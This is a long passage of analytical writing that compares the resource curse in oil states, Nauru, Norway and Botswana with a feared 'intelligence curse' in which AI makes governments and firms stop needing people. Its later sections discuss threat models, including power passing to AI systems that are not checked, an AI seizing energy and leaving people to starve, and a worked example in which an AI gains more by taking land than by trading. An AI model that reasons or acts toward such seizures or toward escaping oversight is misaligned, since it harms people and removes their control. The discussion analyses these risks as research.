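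Studies of income levels find more benefit from resources. *The resource curse exorcised* (2015) finds that major discoveries since 1950 raised income per person over the long term in countries that were not already rich in resources. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses geology to separate the effect of oil from the effect of government quality. It also finds higher income, and no significant damage to the rest of the economy, which is evidence against Dutch disease as a general rule.

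A country can grow more slowly than another and still have a higher income. Suppose two countries start with an income of 100. One strikes oil, jumps to 150 and then grows by 1 percent a year, while the other grows by 2 percent. After twenty years the oil country is at 183 and the other at 149. A researcher who measured growth only after the jump would call the oil country cursed, even though its people were still better off.

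### Does oil prevent democracy?

The evidence on democracy is stronger, though it mostly concerns petroleum. Ross's 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Many later studies have found similar results. In his 2015 review, Ross notes that between 1960 and 2008 no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully moved from dictatorship to democracy.

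Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They argued that oil countries might be undemocratic for reasons that predated oil, which a comparison between countries would miss, so they followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, they found a pattern consistent with a resource curse in only 8. Resource income and democracy rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

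In their reply, Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They made two main objections:

- *No comparison group.* Many oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. Watching only the oil countries hides the gap.
- *Too many early years.* No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. By one estimate, their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

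Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth of oil per person. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500, the difference was fivefold.

This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, and the timing fits rentier theory, which predicts that oil affects politics only when the government gets the money. But Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. The democratic wave of the 1980s and 1990s was strongest in Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Africa, while many of the largest oil producers were in the Middle East. Benjamin Smith and David Waldner argued in 2021 that the curse appears mainly in the Middle East, so something else about the region may have protected its rulers.

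Reverse causation is a less convincing objection. Companies avoid investing in badly governed countries, so if politics determined how much oil countries produced, democracies should produce more. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* also finds that oil holds back democracy and governments' ability to collect taxes, and that ignoring this investment bias makes the harm look smaller than it is.

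### Windfalls in Brazilian towns

Studies inside one country avoid many of these problems, because towns share the same national laws and history. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) studied federal grants to Brazilian towns, which jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike. According to Ross, a 10 percent larger grant increased the corruption that federal auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points. Larger grants also helped mayors win re-election and reduced the education levels of candidates for mayor. The study is evidence about unearned revenue in general, because the grants were not oil money.

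Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) found that towns that received more oil royalties reported higher spending on public services, but that much of the money went missing. Patronage and embezzlement by senior officials probably account for a large part of the missing money.

*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on when windfalls do harm. A 1997 law divides offshore oil royalties among towns by a formula based on their position on the coast, their population and the world oil price, none of which a mayor controls. The researchers followed 939 municipalities through four elections between 2000 and 2012, and judged the strength of each town's institutions by the tax it collected in 2000 as a share of its economy.

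Voters re-elected the sitting mayor in about 30 percent of elections. A typical increase in royalties raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 6.5 percentage points in towns with weak tax collection, but made no detectable difference where tax collection was strong. The dividing line was tax collection of around 4 percent of the local economy, and about 60 percent of the towns fell below it. In towns below it, mayors with more royalties hired more staff and spent more on administration and on their own campaigns.

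The difference between the stronger and weaker towns is harder to identify. Towns that collect little tax also tend to be poor, and sorting towns by income instead gave a similar, though less precise, result. The researchers also got a consistent result using a count of local councils that supervise services such as schools and policing. This count is closer to what they mean by strong institutions, but the data cover only two elections, and some towns may have set up their councils after the oil money arrived.

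None of the Brazilian studies directly tests whether taxpayers watch their government more closely. A field experiment by Laura Paler (2013) with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia comes closer. Ross reports that villagers assigned to a tax did more to monitor their officials, while those assigned to a windfall did not. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) found that local public services in Colombia improved when an updated land register brought in more property tax. It compared this with the effect of oil royalties and concluded that taxation is associated with better government.

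### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres that had about 10,000 people in the 1990s. Foreigners began mining its phosphate, which is used in fertiliser, in 1907. The island became independent in 1968 and took over the mines two years later. For a time its income per person was among the highest in the world. The government charged no income tax, provided free health care and schooling, and employed most of the workforce.

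Everyone knew the phosphate would run out, so Nauru's government put part of the income into trust funds. At their peak around 1991, these held an estimated 1.3 billion Australian dollars, or about 130,000 per person. By 2002 only about 138 million was left. The government had borrowed heavily to cover its deficits and had lost money to frauds and on hotels, an oversized airline and a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. In 2004 creditors took its best-known property, an office tower in Melbourne.

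By then mining had stripped about four-fifths of the island. From 2001 Nauru earned much of its income by holding asylum seekers for Australia. Its mineral had many possible buyers, but Australia was the only customer for this service. Nauru did not introduce an income tax until 2014.

Nauru held free elections throughout, unlike the dictatorships that oil money has kept in power. But voters who paid no income tax had less reason to demand proper accounts, and the trusts published little about their investments. Some decline was unavoidable on a small, remote island with nothing else to export, but Nauru could have avoided losing nine-tenths of its savings.

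### What protected Norway

Norway also started a fund, and NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) put its value at 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026. That is nearly 4 million kroner for every Norwegian. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) calls it the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world.

The fund invests only abroad, which limits Dutch disease because most of the oil money never has to be exchanged for kroner. Since 2001 governments have also followed a rule that they should spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return, now set at 3 percent a year, or about 660 billion kroner. The fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a government that spent according to each quarter's results would struggle to plan its budget.

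Norway's parliament could abandon the rule at any time, and Nauru's experience shows that a fund alone is no protection. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy with a professional civil service for generations before it found oil in 1969. Terry Lynn Karl, whose 1997 book Bhavnani and colleagues quote, argues that these institutions settled disputes through routine procedures, corrected mistakes and limited attempts to use political influence to get the money. Norway was also already prosperous, so its government felt little need for new revenue. It kept taxing its citizens heavily, so they still had reason to care how it spent money.

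### Botswana and De Beers

Botswana started out much poorer than Norway. At independence in 1966 it had about 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates, according to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson in *An African Success Story* (2003). Prospectors from De Beers, the diamond company, found a major deposit in 1967. The economy then grew by an average of 7.7 percent a year until 1998.

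Acemoglu and colleagues argue that Botswana's advantage was political. Tswana chiefs traditionally had to listen to criticism in public assemblies, and British rule had been too light to destroy this custom. The new country's leaders owned cattle and wanted secure property rights. In 1967 a law gave mineral rights to the nation instead of individual tribes. President Seretse Khama's own people, who lived where De Beers had found the diamonds, gave up their claim, which removed an obvious cause of conflict.

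The government then negotiated better terms as the mines became more important to De Beers.

| Year | What Botswana obtained |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 15 percent of the company that mines its diamonds |
| 1975 | 50 percent of that company, now called Debswana |
| 2011 | De Beers' agreement to move its main sales operation from London to Botswana |
| 2025 | The right to sell 30 percent of Debswana's diamonds itself for five years, then 40 percent |
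| 2026 (proposed) | 30 percent of De Beers itself, up from 15 percent |

In this case, hold-up favoured the poorer side, because De Beers had spent heavily on mines it could not move. About 70 percent of its diamonds come from Botswana, according to IDEX Online's *Botswana will Double De Beers Stake to 30%*. Botswana also had a right of first refusal when the mining group Anglo American put its 85 percent of De Beers up for sale, according to Reuters' *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer* (2026). Botswana had earlier sought more than half of the company, according to IDEX Online's *Botswana Closer than Ever to De Beers Deal*. In November 2026 President Duma Boko announced that Botswana would take 30 percent and become the largest single shareholder, although the sale is not yet final.

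The larger stake will give Botswana more influence over a business in trouble. Motseta (2026), in *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers*, reports that a fall in diamond sales shrank the country's economy last year, as laboratory-grown stones took customers and Chinese luxury spending declined. Botswana avoided corruption on the scale of many oil states, but it did not develop enough other exports to replace diamonds. It bargained well with De Beers, but that could not protect it from falling demand for mined diamonds.

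Botswana's politics also had something in common with those of Brazil's towns. One party won every election from independence until 2024, when it lost during the diamond slump. The elections were genuine, and the party's leaders handed over power peacefully.

### How large the effect is

Oil income makes countries less democratic, but the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross estimate how much a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale changes over five years when its oil income rises by one standard deviation, about $2,600 per person. The score falls by about 1 point if they assume the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume it began in 1984. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3 percent of the changes in oil producers' scores. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because the sample includes countries that were already democratic, where oil has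 no consistent effect.

The effect is most likely when the income comes from petroleum, goes directly to the government and lasts for many years. Ross finds that short-lived changes in revenue make little difference, perhaps because a ruler needs time to build a network of people who depend on his payments. The income also does the most harm where courts, auditors and legislatures are already weak. There is no good evidence that resource income generally harms economic growth.

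Norway and Botswana are only two countries, and historians chose them because they turned out well, but the Brazilian results make it more plausible that institutions protected both countries. Resource income can also weaken the institutions that would otherwise control it, when politicians dismantle the rules that keep them from the money. A country with weak checks therefore has a much better chance of strengthening them before the income arrives, when officials have less to lose.

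## Whether income from AI would free governments and firms from needing people

Oil gave some governments an income that required few workers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could give governments and companies a similar income almost everywhere, and that they would then lose their main reason to invest in ordinary people. The argument has four steps:

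1. *Need.* Governments and companies look after people who bring them money or could threaten their power. A state builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. Technology firms offer free meals and laundry because good engineers can leave for a competitor.
2. *Replacement.* AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work.
3. *Income.* Profits go to the companies that own AI or use it in place of staff, and governments live by taxing those companies.
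4. *Neglect.* Spending on schools, wages and welfare no longer brings a return, so it shrinks.

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on educating a child, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $400,000. If it collects 34 percent of the increase, about the share of GDP that rich countries take in tax, it gets back $136,000. If competition from AI halves the increase, the government gets back $68,000, which is $32,000 less than it spent.

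But governments also spend heavily on people who will never earn them anything. Rich democracies pay for pensions and health care for retired people, who can vote and whose children expect the same treatment later. Pensioners' past work does not explain why governments keep paying after they retire. The argument therefore holds only if people lose political power along with their economic value.

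In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago expected the outcome to become permanent within one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most economic activity becomes widely available. Oil affected democracy far more slowly. Its measured effect over five years was small, and short windfalls made little difference.

### How much governments depend on workers now

The figures below come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The OECD is a group of 38 mostly rich countries.

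| Share of tax revenue in 2023 (%) | OECD average | United States | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 23.0 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 38.4 | 22.2 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 28.8 |
| Taxes on goods and services | 31.3 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| Property and other taxes | 7.7 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Personal income tax falls on pensions, investments and self-employment as well as wages. In the 29 countries that reported a breakdown to the OECD (2025), wages were the largest source of this tax in every country and supplied at least 60 percent of it in 24. If wages supply 70 percent in a typical country, income tax on wages and social contributions together make up about 42 percent of all tax revenue. Governments also tax much of what workers buy with their pay.

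This dependence has outlasted earlier waves of automation. Personal income tax and social contributions made up about 45 percent of tax revenue in OECD countries in 1965 and 50 percent in 2023, although the OECD has gained members since 1965. In 2024, average tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP, mainly because governments collected more from labour (OECD, 2025). However, between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax that came from wages fell in most countries, while the shares from capital and self-employment rose. Most of this shift happened before generative AI was in wide use.

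Drago and Laine suggest watching for when government revenue looks more like an oil state's than the OECD average. Revenue had not begun to shift that way by 2023. The test is crude, however, because corporate tax already supplied 29 percent of Norway's tax revenue and 32 percent of Colombia's, and both countries hold free elections.

The tax figures are also too early to show much about AI. The latest average breakdown in the OECD's *Tax revenue context* is still for 2023. More recent figures on working time, from the American tracker cited earlier, show small savings, which suggests that employers still needed nearly all their staff in August 2026. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone senior. The early findings of falling junior recruitment fit this, though they have other possible explanations.

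Labour's share of national income is a slower signal. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. Carvalho thinks it fell dramatically as companies moved factories abroad and unions weakened, but notes that this did not cause mass unemployment. A further drop of a few percentage points would therefore be weak evidence for the intelligence curse.

Most governments might not receive much income from AI. Carvalho points out that an American AI company could book its foreign profits in a tax haven by charging its local subsidiaries to use its intellectual property. A country without AI companies of its own would then lose income tax as its workers lost their jobs, and gain little corporate tax. Without the revenue of an oil state, its government would still want citizens to be productive, but would have less money to spend on them. The comparison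 with oil states works best for the United States, China and perhaps a few other countries that host large AI companies.

### How the pressure could spread

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on any one source of income. People steer the economy and the state deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But these systems also serve people because they need them to function. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of American GDP, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. Since every economy and state so far has needed people, it is easy to underestimate how much that need makes them serve people.

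They make the same argument about culture. Only people used to pass on beliefs and customs, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep harmful beliefs in circulation for much longer.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a democratic government would correct an economy that neglects people. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government that makes up for lost wages also gains power over the people it pays.

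Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 of it. AI doubles output to 200 but cuts wages to 20. The government taxes the other 180 at about 22 percent and gives workers the 40 it raises. They have 60 again, but two-thirds of it now comes from the government, which could stop paying.

Kulveit and colleagues call an outcome like this, in which people remain comfortable but lose influence, *relative disempowerment*. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and intertribal ties are in some ways livelier than ever, but whose cultures have little influence within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, people could no longer afford necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

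Drago and Laine mostly expect power to pass to the people who control AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves, because a company that checks every AI decision may lose to one that does not. If so, company owners would gradually lose control too.

These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are. Tobacco is also a mixed example, because the industry's economic power delayed heavy taxes and restrictions but didn't stop many governments from eventually imposing them.

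### Votes, soldiers and customers

Carvalho gives a historical reason to worry about voting rights. Drawing on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, he argues that European elites shared wealth and power with democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered their safety and their factories. If machines did the work, strikes would threaten elites far less.

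Carvalho thinks AI could make elites more independent than they have ever been. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm its land and clean its house. The family sells nothing and employs nobody, so the government has no sales, wages or profits to tax. It could still tax the land and the factory, but OECD countries now get only about 5 percent of their tax revenue from property.

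Carvalho also mentions another explanation of democracy, that elections let rival elites share power. Elites who valued elections for that reason would want to keep them even if they needed no workers. He fears that AI would give them a common interest in ending elections. Rival elites showed little sign of such an interest in 2026, when the US government banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies and the heads of AI companies attacked one another in public.

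People in democracies also start with the vote, so someone would have to take it from them. A more likely danger is that elections continue but have less effect on what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

Soldiers and police also protect people, because they can refuse orders and because a government has to be careful about harming the communities they come from. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could weaken both protections. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases helped to suppress it. But people still carried out the arrests. As long as governments need people who can refuse to use force, citizens keep some power even if they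 pay no tax. Decisions about autonomous weapons may therefore matter more than changes in where governments get their revenue.

A ruler's fear of revolt can help people who have neither votes nor much economic value. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share resource income when they face a credible threat to their power. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance could remove the threat, and that a ruler who shares income out of fear can stop once he feels safe.

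Consumer demand protects people less than their votes or their service as soldiers, because it gives them leverage only if they have an income from somewhere else. Companies need customers, but a company that gives people $100 to spend on its products has given away $100 worth of products. It would do better to make things for buyers who already have money, such as governments, investors and other companies.

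### Objections to the comparison with oil

An oil state earns rent because it owns something scarce. But AI companies compete, and they have to keep spending on chips, electricity and research because their models soon become outdated. If competition keeps prices close to costs, most of the benefit goes to users, and little profit remains to fund a government.

This is a good objection to the claim about government income, but it is weaker against the rest of the argument because, as Carvalho himself points out, a cheap AI system can replace a worker as easily as an expensive one can. Cheap AI would reduce the power of the companies that build models, but the mutual dependence between owners and workers could end without a monopoly. Profits might also go to businesses built on top of the models. Carvalho gives the example of the internet. Investors in the 1990s expected suppliers of network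 equipment such as Cisco to earn the most from it, but Google, Facebook and Amazon did.

AI companies can also bargain with a government because they can shift their profits, and eventually their new data centres, to another country, whereas De Beers could not move its mines out of Botswana. Carvalho expects governments that lose income tax to strike a deal with the AI sector, which would gain influence over how they spend the money. Power might then pass to companies more than to the state.

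In other respects, Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. AI does not run out, so a government would have less reason to develop other industries. It could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs. But income from AI could be unsteady. In 2024, corporate tax revenue fell by 2.2 percent of GDP in Norway and 1.8 percent in Colombia. A government that relied on a few AI companies could face similar swings, and so would have some reason to want other taxpayers.

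Another objection is that established democracies managed oil well. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea of a resource curse, though he is discussing whether oil and gas drive out manufacturing. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions protected Norway, and cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the political harm of oil discoveries.

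Norway offers limited reassurance about AI because its people had both strong institutions and economic leverage throughout. Oil made the country rich without replacing its workers, so it still gets 45 percent of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions. Norway's experience therefore cannot show whether the institutions would have been enough without the leverage.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum, raised further objections when *The Intelligence Curse* appeared there. One said that the standard account of the resource curse is unproven, and that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to be useful examples. The reply cited historical work on how a state's sources of revenue shape it. In nineteenth-century Peru, income from guano, a fertiliser, allowed the state to abolish a tax and put off building a modern tax system. This history supports the link between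 revenue and the state's ability to govern, but it does not show that oil wealth generally makes people poorer, and the statistical evidence on that is still mixed.

Another reader thought the series put too much weight on slow economic forces, when a coup, propaganda or lobbying could take away people's power much sooner. The reply was that propaganda is a separate problem, which the series mentions only in passing, but that coups and lobbying become easier once people have no economic role. That seems right for coups, which sometimes fail because workers and officials refuse to cooperate. But it also means a country could lose its democracy to a coup while its tax revenue still looked normal.

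Elites may also care about other people for moral, religious or patriotic reasons. Carvalho doubts that this would last if the rich no longer worked or traded with anyone else. But generosity would require less sacrifice if AI made the economy much larger. In an economy ten times today's size, giving everyone today's average income would take 10 percent of output, and in one a hundred times the size it would take 1 percent. This is the best reason to doubt predictions of mass poverty. People who depended on generosity would have no way to insist on being paid, however, and Drago and Laine warn against relying on any arrangement in which people have no power.

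### Sharing the income

The simplest remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. A government could also set up a fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. But a parliament could cut the basic income in any annual budget or spend the fund, as Nauru did with most of its savings. Shares held in people's own names would be harder to take away.

Owning shares may not preserve people's influence, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Households could also fall behind if they owned shares in the wrong companies or sold their shares during a bad year.

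Drago and Laine put more hope in keeping people's work valuable for longer. They want developers to build tools that people direct instead of agents that work alone. They also favour cheap open models that small businesses can adapt with their own data and local knowledge. Later, each person might have an AI system, trained closely on their judgement, that earns money for them. The state would tax the person instead of the system.

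They present this as a way to buy time. In 2025 they calculated from existing trends that it would take almost seven years for AI to be able to do software tasks that take a person a month, with 80 percent reliability, though they expected breakthroughs to shorten that. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026, which suggests the time available is shorter. Comparative advantage might keep some human work worthwhile afterwards, but possibly at very low wages.

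Companies won't buy tools that need a human operator unless the person and the tool together do better than a machine alone, or a government subsidises or requires such tools. Kulveit and colleagues support taxes on AI income and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

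Carvalho focuses on preventing any group from gaining too much control. He wants competition regulators to examine who controls companies through chains of ownership, as well as prices and market shares. Suppose an investor buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion in total but owns about 30 percent of that value.

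He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens did for its councils and juries, because randomly chosen citizens are less likely to have ties to the AI sector. However, such legislators may lack expertise and do not answer to voters. He argues that countries outside the United States should build their own AI systems, partly so that they have AI companies to tax.

Some of these measures can wait longer than others. Tools that complement workers are useful only before AI replaces those workers. A public fund can buy shares later, but they may cost far more by then, and a government could take them without paying only if it were stronger than the companies. Voters could introduce a basic income at almost any time, as long as elections still decide who governs and the police and army still obey the result. Protecting elections and human control of armed force therefore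 comes first, because people who lose those may be unable to get any of the other measures.

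## When the stronger side no longer needed the weaker

Citizens whose work has lost its value may be neglected, and those who still own something valuable face the worse danger that others may take it. Traders and officials in North America once needed Native nations as hunters and military allies, so they had reasons to leave those nations on their land. Those reasons disappeared wherever settlers came to want the land more than anything its inhabitants could sell.

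### From ally to obstacle

Deerskin merchants needed hunters with a large territory, but cotton planters wanted that land without the hunters on it. By the early 1800s, deer had become so scarce in the Choctaw homeland that hunters had to go west of the Mississippi (O'Brien 2001, *Mushulatubbee and Choctaw Removal*). By then the cotton gin, which separates the fibre from the seeds, had made cotton profitable across the region.

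The Choctaw remained useful as allies for a little longer. They helped the Americans defeat the British in the War of 1812, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Choctaw*. After that war, no European power remained in the area for the Choctaw to play off against the United States.

The Choctaw had not stopped trading. O'Brien describes leading families who raised livestock, grew cotton with enslaved labour and sold food and baskets. From 1819, chiefs welcomed missionaries, who taught English, arithmetic and new farming methods. The Choctaw were still capable trading partners, but the land they farmed was unavailable to settlers.

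Between 1801 and 1825 the Choctaw gave up nearly 22 million acres in seven treaties, according to Choctaw Nation's *Choctaw Resistance to Removal from Ancient Homeland (Part 2)* (2014). During the 1820 negotiations, Andrew Jackson assured them that the United States would never seek their land again. That year's treaty gave them about 13 million acres in the west in exchange for part of their homeland, according to The Encyclopedia of Oklahoma History and Culture's *Choctaw*, but few families moved.

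Jackson became president in 1829. In January 1830 Mississippi extended its laws over Choctaw territory, and in May Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised him to negotiate the removal of the eastern nations. The Choctaw signed first. In the Treaty of Dancing Rabbit Creek of 27 September 1830, they ceded "the entire country they own and possess" east of the Mississippi and agreed to leave within three years. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Treaty of Dancing Rabbit Creek (1830)* puts the area at more than 10 million acres. Ian Thompson, a Choctaw scholar, told PBS Wisconsin that the negotiation was "practically at gunpoint", because the Americans threatened to invade a nation that had fought beside them.

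Rivalry among the chiefs made the Americans' task easier. Mushulatubbee, who led the eastern division, lost his position after agreeing to an earlier cession. He then let American officials know he would support removal if they recognised him as the legitimate leader. O'Brien thinks it matters less whether such chiefs sold out than whether they realised that success in the American economy would make them more dependent on the United States.

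About 12,000 people made the journey between 1830 and 1834, according to Choctaw Nation's *A New Chahta Homeland* (2021). The government failed to provide enough supplies, a blizzard struck in the first winter, and cholera broke out the next year. Estimates of the deaths vary:

- The Oklahoma State Department of Education (2014) gives a figure of more than 2,500.
- Another account by the Choctaw Nation says that over a quarter of those who moved between 1831 and 1833 died.
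- The University of Oklahoma says that the nation lost about a fourth of its people and that 12,000 survived, which implies about 4,000 deaths.

Many of the dead were elders, who took knowledge of history and government with them.

The Choctaw's declining usefulness helps explain why the United States had so little reason to hold back, but not why Americans wanted the land. O'Brien attributes that to a growing settler population, cotton, gold on some Native land, and racism.

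### Where few settlers wanted the land

Much of northern Canada was too cold for farming, and the fur trade there lasted well into the twentieth century. The Hudson's Bay Company still needed Cree and Dene hunters, and it had no use for their land without them.

The company transferred its lands to Canada in 1870. Between 1871 and 1877, the Canadian government made seven treaties with Native nations, mainly to open the prairies to farmers and a railway. It showed little interest in most of the land farther north until prospectors became interested in it. It negotiated Treaty 8 in 1899, after the Klondike gold rush, and Treaty 11 in 1921, the year after an oil discovery beside the Mackenzie River.

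The same government acted earlier where settlers wanted land than where they did not. Although northern hunters suffered from epidemics, low fur prices and government-backed boarding schools that took their children, nobody expelled whole nations from the subarctic to make room for farms.

### How trade can pay when one side is better at everything

Economists usually answer the fear that a more capable partner will have no use for a less capable one by pointing to comparative advantage. Even if one side is better at making everything, both can gain if each concentrates on what it can make by giving up less of other goods than its partner would.

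Suppose an AI system with one chip can either produce 100 machine designs a day or use a robot to make 20 repairs. A person can produce one design or make four repairs a day.

| | Designs per day | Repairs per day | Designs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The AI system needs four repairs. Doing them itself would take a fifth of the day and leave it with 80 designs. If it gives a person 8 designs in exchange for the repairs, it keeps 92. The person ends the day with 8 designs instead of the one they could have made themselves.

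The AI system would trade at most 20 designs for the repairs, because it would lose that many by doing the repairs itself. As AI improves, whether this maximum rises or falls depends on what AI gets better at.

| AI system's abilities | Designs per day | Repairs per day | Most it would pay for four repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 20 designs |
| Ten times better at designs | 1,000 | 20 | 200 designs |
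| Ten times better at both | 1,000 | 200 | 20 designs |
| Twenty times better at repairs | 100 | 400 | 1 design |

An AI system that becomes much better at its own speciality can therefore offer people more for their work and still gain from the trade. If it improves equally at everything, the most it would offer stays the same, although the person's share of total output shrinks. If it improves at the person's own job, the gain from trade can disappear. With the last set of abilities, the AI system would offer at most one design, which the person could have made alone.

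The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs in this way even if AI surpassed them at everything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) summarise his reasoning that AI will be so good at its most valuable tasks that using it for anything else will be extremely wasteful.

They add that the outcome depends on which resource AI systems lack. AI systems can copy themselves, so they are unlikely to run short of time, but they may run short of chips or energy. If chips are scarce, an AI system could gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, the system would do better to do the work itself, because people need energy too, and it might seize the power supply and leave them to starve.

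### What work would pay

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. He assumes that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing. Restrepo is a Yale economist and has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.

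If a person's work would take *α* units of computing power, and one more unit adds *A* to the economy's output, the person's long-run wage is *A* × *α*. People earn what the computing power they save could have produced elsewhere, which is the ceiling of 20 designs in the example.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy and advancing science, while hospitality, crafts and live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If only people did repairs, for example, the number of repairs would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would hold back growth.

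Some supplementary work may never be worth automating, so it might remain human work. But it would pay less than the ceiling, because a higher wage would make it profitable to automate.

Restrepo still finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside it. This holds for workers as a whole, but particular groups could still lose a great deal. If progress in AI methods limits how fast work is automated, workers may earn high wages until AI can do the last task that needs their skill, and then take a sudden pay cut.

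Labour's share of income nevertheless falls towards zero. The share can be no more than *H*/(*H* + *Q*), where *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human work and *Q* is the computing power that exists. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all computers today. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers, so computing power would have to double about 16 times before the limit on labour's share fell to half. With the higher estimate for the brain, it would take about 23 doublings. These figures give only a sense of scale. If AI can do a job with far less computing power than a brain uses, as a calculator does with arithmetic, labour's share would fall much sooner.

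Other models give different results. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), physical work takes so much computing power to automate that people could keep doing it for a long time and earn a positive share of income. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that automation can dramatically affect wages even before it reaches every task. Restrepo's conclusions about the long run are therefore of little use for predicting the decades before it.

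Restrepo's results are more encouraging about people's pay than about their bargaining power. If employers pay people exactly what the replacement computing power would cost, they lose nothing when those people leave. He observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". People would still need their wages, so the dependence would be almost entirely on their side.

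### When taking pays better than trading

The zone without AI would also have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee about wages fails if such resources are scarce. He replies that people own land as well as their labour, and that their combined income from both would still rise.

Comparative advantage shows how two sides can gain from exchange given what each owns, but it does not show that the stronger side will let the weaker keep its property. The Choctaw owned land that was becoming more valuable every year, and they lost it because of that value.

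In the worked example, the AI system has 92 designs left each day after giving a person 8 for the repairs. If the person's land and electricity could run another half a chip, the system could take them and produce 150 designs a day, or 130 after giving up 20 to do the repairs itself. It would then have 38 more designs a day than it gets from trade, even though trade benefits both sides. As in the zinc example, it would trade only if it would lose more than that to resistance or punishment.

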